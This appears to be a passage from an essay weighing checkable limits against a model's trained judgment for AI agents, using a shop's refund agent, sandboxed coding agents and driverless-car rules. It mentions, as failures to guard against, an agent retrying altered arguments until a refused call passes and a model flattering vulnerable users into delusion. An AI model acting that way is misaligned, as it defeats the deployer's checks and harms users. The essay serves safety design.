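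Regulators don't treat the boundary as proof of safety either. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including its geographic limits, weather and lighting. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe the rules as relying more on this monitoring, and on a documented case that the system is safe, than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

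### From "inside the envelope" to "acceptable"

The driving example points to the main objection to the argument. A program can verify that an action *a* is in the envelope *E*. For the scope to be acceptable, the deployer needs something much stronger:

harm(*a*, *c*) ≤ *L* for every action *a* in *E* and every context *c*

Here *L* is the most harm the deployer will tolerate from one action, and the contexts are all the situations in which the agent might take it. The shop's manager can't examine every context, so the manager considers some, finds the harm tolerable, and generalises to the rest. The syntactic check has moved the need to generalise from the model to the manager.

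The manager's prediction can fail even if the form of the calls stays the same. Suppose the shop starts selling $200 gift cards. A customer spends one, reports that it arrived damaged and gets $200 back. That customer can spend the $200 on anything in the shop, whereas lying about a lamp only gained someone a lamp, so many more people may find it worth lying. The tool, the ceiling and the thirty-day limit are all still the ones the manager approved.

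A change to a tool can have the same effect, as when a refund starts to cancel the product's warranty too.

### A judgment that people can inspect

Defenders of checkable limits can reply that people are better placed than the model to make this prediction. People can make it before launch, without a customer pressing them for an answer, and can write down their reasons so that a colleague can disagree. Anyone at the shop can read a list of three tools and ask what happens if someone buys a gift card, whereas nobody can tell from a model's weights which stories it will accept.

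A single judgment also fails differently from many small ones. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 cases and each judgment has a 1% chance of being wrong. If a model judges each case independently, the shop should expect about 100 mistakes. If people make one judgment for all the cases, there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average is the same, but an error in the single judgment could ruin the shop, so it is worth spending more time on. In practice, a model's errors aren't fully independent, because a lie that works once will probably work again.

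The reply is weak because it assumes that people make the judgment only once. They have to notice whenever the products, customers or tools change in a way that matters, and then make the judgment again. The shop can manage this for three tools, but it is much harder for an agent that finds and combines new tools as it works, which Surapani and colleagues describe as increasingly common. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories created between November 2024 and February 2026, or about 11,000 a month. A deployer would use only a tiny fraction of these, but someone has to review each one it uses.

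### A bound that holds however the model behaves

The better defence of checkable limits is that they work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. Like the theorem about authority ceilings, the $60,000 maximum loss on the shop's 1,000 eligible orders holds whether the model behaves well, makes mistakes or is controlled by an attacker. The shop needs to understand its orders and payment system to rely on this limit, but not how the model generalises. If it can tolerate a $60,000 loss, it has avoided the generalisation problem for this kind of harm.

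Bhattarai and Vu base their case for deterministic limits on this distinction. They argue that better alignment can't replace a gate, because alignment concerns what a model is inclined to do, while authorisation concerns what it is allowed to do.

But open-ended work needs general tools, which raise the bound on losses. For a coding agent that may run any Python program, the worst case could include deleting the company's code and publishing its passwords. The bound would still be correct, but few companies would tolerate a loss of that size. Bhattarai and Vu reply that a deployer can add any legitimate action to the permitted set, and that excluding free-form execution is an advantage. This works for a refund agent, but a large part of a coding agent's job is running code that nobody listed beforehand.

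The company can lower the bound without taking away the general tool by giving the agent a copy of the code in a sandbox, a separate machine with no passwords or network connection. The agent could then ruin the copy and waste computing time, but do little other harm. The bound rises again when someone adds the agent's changes to the real product, because the changes may contain a hidden fault. A person or a model then has to judge what the code does. The sandbox postpones that judgment until there is finished work to examine, which is an advantage.

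### The case for trained judgment

Some harms have no form that a program could check. Baracaldo cites incidents in which conversations with language models led people into delusional thinking that put lives in danger. A model that flatters and agrees with such a person may use only ordinary words, and an allowlist of harmless sentences would make it useless for conversation. She finds no deterministic mechanism that prevents this harm and concludes that a soft one is the best available. Machines also can't currently enforce a law such as the EU's data protection regulation directly, because people first have to break it down into smaller requirements.

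Advocates of trained judgment can also argue that fixed limits prevent useful work. DRIFT's fixed plan, for example, prevented some, and a model's judgment recovered most of it. An assistant that stops at every unforeseen problem will be little help to a person who relies on it to deal with such problems.

On this view, systems should get better at handling new situations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong discusses how an AI might extend its concepts sensibly when circumstances change. For example, a system that has learned to recognise hot dogs may have to decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as one. The conservative approach would exclude it or ask a person, whereas Armstrong wants to know when a system can work out the right extension itself. Success would weaken the first premise of the argument instead of working around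 it.

Bhattarai and Vu object that learned judgment becomes less reliable when several agents depend on one another. If each agent is right 94.3% of the time and one error spoils the result, a chain of ten is right only 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no agent corrects an earlier agent's error. They also point out that a defence that fails 5% of the time offers little assurance when one failure can reveal a password.

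Fixed limits and judgment work best against different harms. A fixed limit is clearly better at preventing password theft, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and the agent seldom needs to see the password. Only judgment can help in a conversation with a vulnerable person. Refunds need both, since a program can cap the amount but someone has to decide whether to believe the customer.

### Who makes each judgment

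Every type of scope needs someone to judge meaning at some point. The types differ in who does so, when, and how a mistake comes to light:

| Type of scope | Who judges meaning | When | On what information | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and argument lists | Staff who write the lists | Before launch, and after changes | What each tool does | Permitted calls cause harm without any alert |
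| Sandbox | Administrators | Before launch, and after changes | Which files and hosts the work needs | Damage in the workspace, or leaks through a permitted host |
| Fixed inputs | Researchers who test the system, and staff who label cases | Before launch, and when staff create each record | Test results and the case itself | Wrong results for mislabelled or untested cases |
| Fixed outputs | Staff who vet the list, and the model that chooses from it | Before launch, and at every answer | The wording, then the case | Valid answers that go to the wrong people |
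| Type of task | A model, classifier or employee | At every request | The stated role and the conversation | Off-topic answers and wrongful refusals |
| Level of risk | A classifier or a person | At every action that no fixed rule settles | The request, the action and sometimes its effects | Harmful approvals and needless blocks |
| Compiled policy | Translators, and whoever records the facts | Before launch, and when someone records a fact | The written policy and the evidence | The same wrong decision in every similar case |
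| Policy for one task | The model that writes it | At the start of the task | The user's request | Blocked steps, or permissions the task didn't need |
| Data labels | Programmers who choose labels and exceptions | Before launch | Where each piece of data comes from | A stranger's text counts as trusted, or useful work stops |

Mistakes made in handling individual requests tend to be easier to find than mistakes made before launch, because a reviewer can sample conversations and compare them with the intended scope. A mistake made before launch may leave nothing unusual in the logs. For example, a log of gift-card refunds would show only successful calls, so the shop would have to check its accounts or talk to its customers to discover the problem.

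### When the argument is sound

The argument works for a particular kind of harm if the following conditions hold:

- The check measures that harm, such as the amount of money paid out.
- Every action that could cause the harm has to pass the check.
- Neither the model nor an attacker can change the facts that the check relies on.
- The deployer can tolerate the worst total that the check allows, in any context.
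- Stopping at the edge is safe, or the deployer has provided a safe fallback.
- Someone reviews the limit when a tool, a product or the group of users changes.

The refund agent can meet these conditions for money but not for its emails, because the shop checks the address but not what the email promises. The taxi's map limit meets them for driving outside the area, but not for collisions inside it.

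Only the last condition requires people to keep exercising judgment after launch, and it is probably the easiest to neglect. A deployer can make neglect less likely by giving each permission an expiry date, so that the agent loses it unless someone renews it. But renewal is also a semantic judgment, and people may approve renewals without reviewing them, as they do with permission prompts.

### What the model must still supply

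A bound on the worst case is little help in predicting ordinary losses. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 eligible customers report damage to a $60 item, and 10 of them are lying. An agent that accepts every claim pays the liars $600, while one that examines the photographs well enough to catch 8 of them pays $120. Both agents work under the same $60,000 bound, so the difference comes entirely from the model's skill and its disposition to use it.

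The shop also relies on the model's dispositions for behaviour that its checks don't measure. The agent should tell customers the truth about their claims and answer them before the deadline. If the software refuses a call, the agent shouldn't keep changing the arguments until one gets through. These dispositions have to carry over to customers and complaints that weren't in any test, so the shop still depends on generalisation inside the envelope.

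The model may also be the first to encounter a change that makes the limits outdated. If forty customers sent the same photograph of a broken lamp in one morning, each refund could pass every check unless one of the checks already compared photographs. A well-disposed agent might notice and stop issuing refunds. But none of its three tools lets it contact an employee, so the shop would have to add a tool for that before the agent could report the problem.
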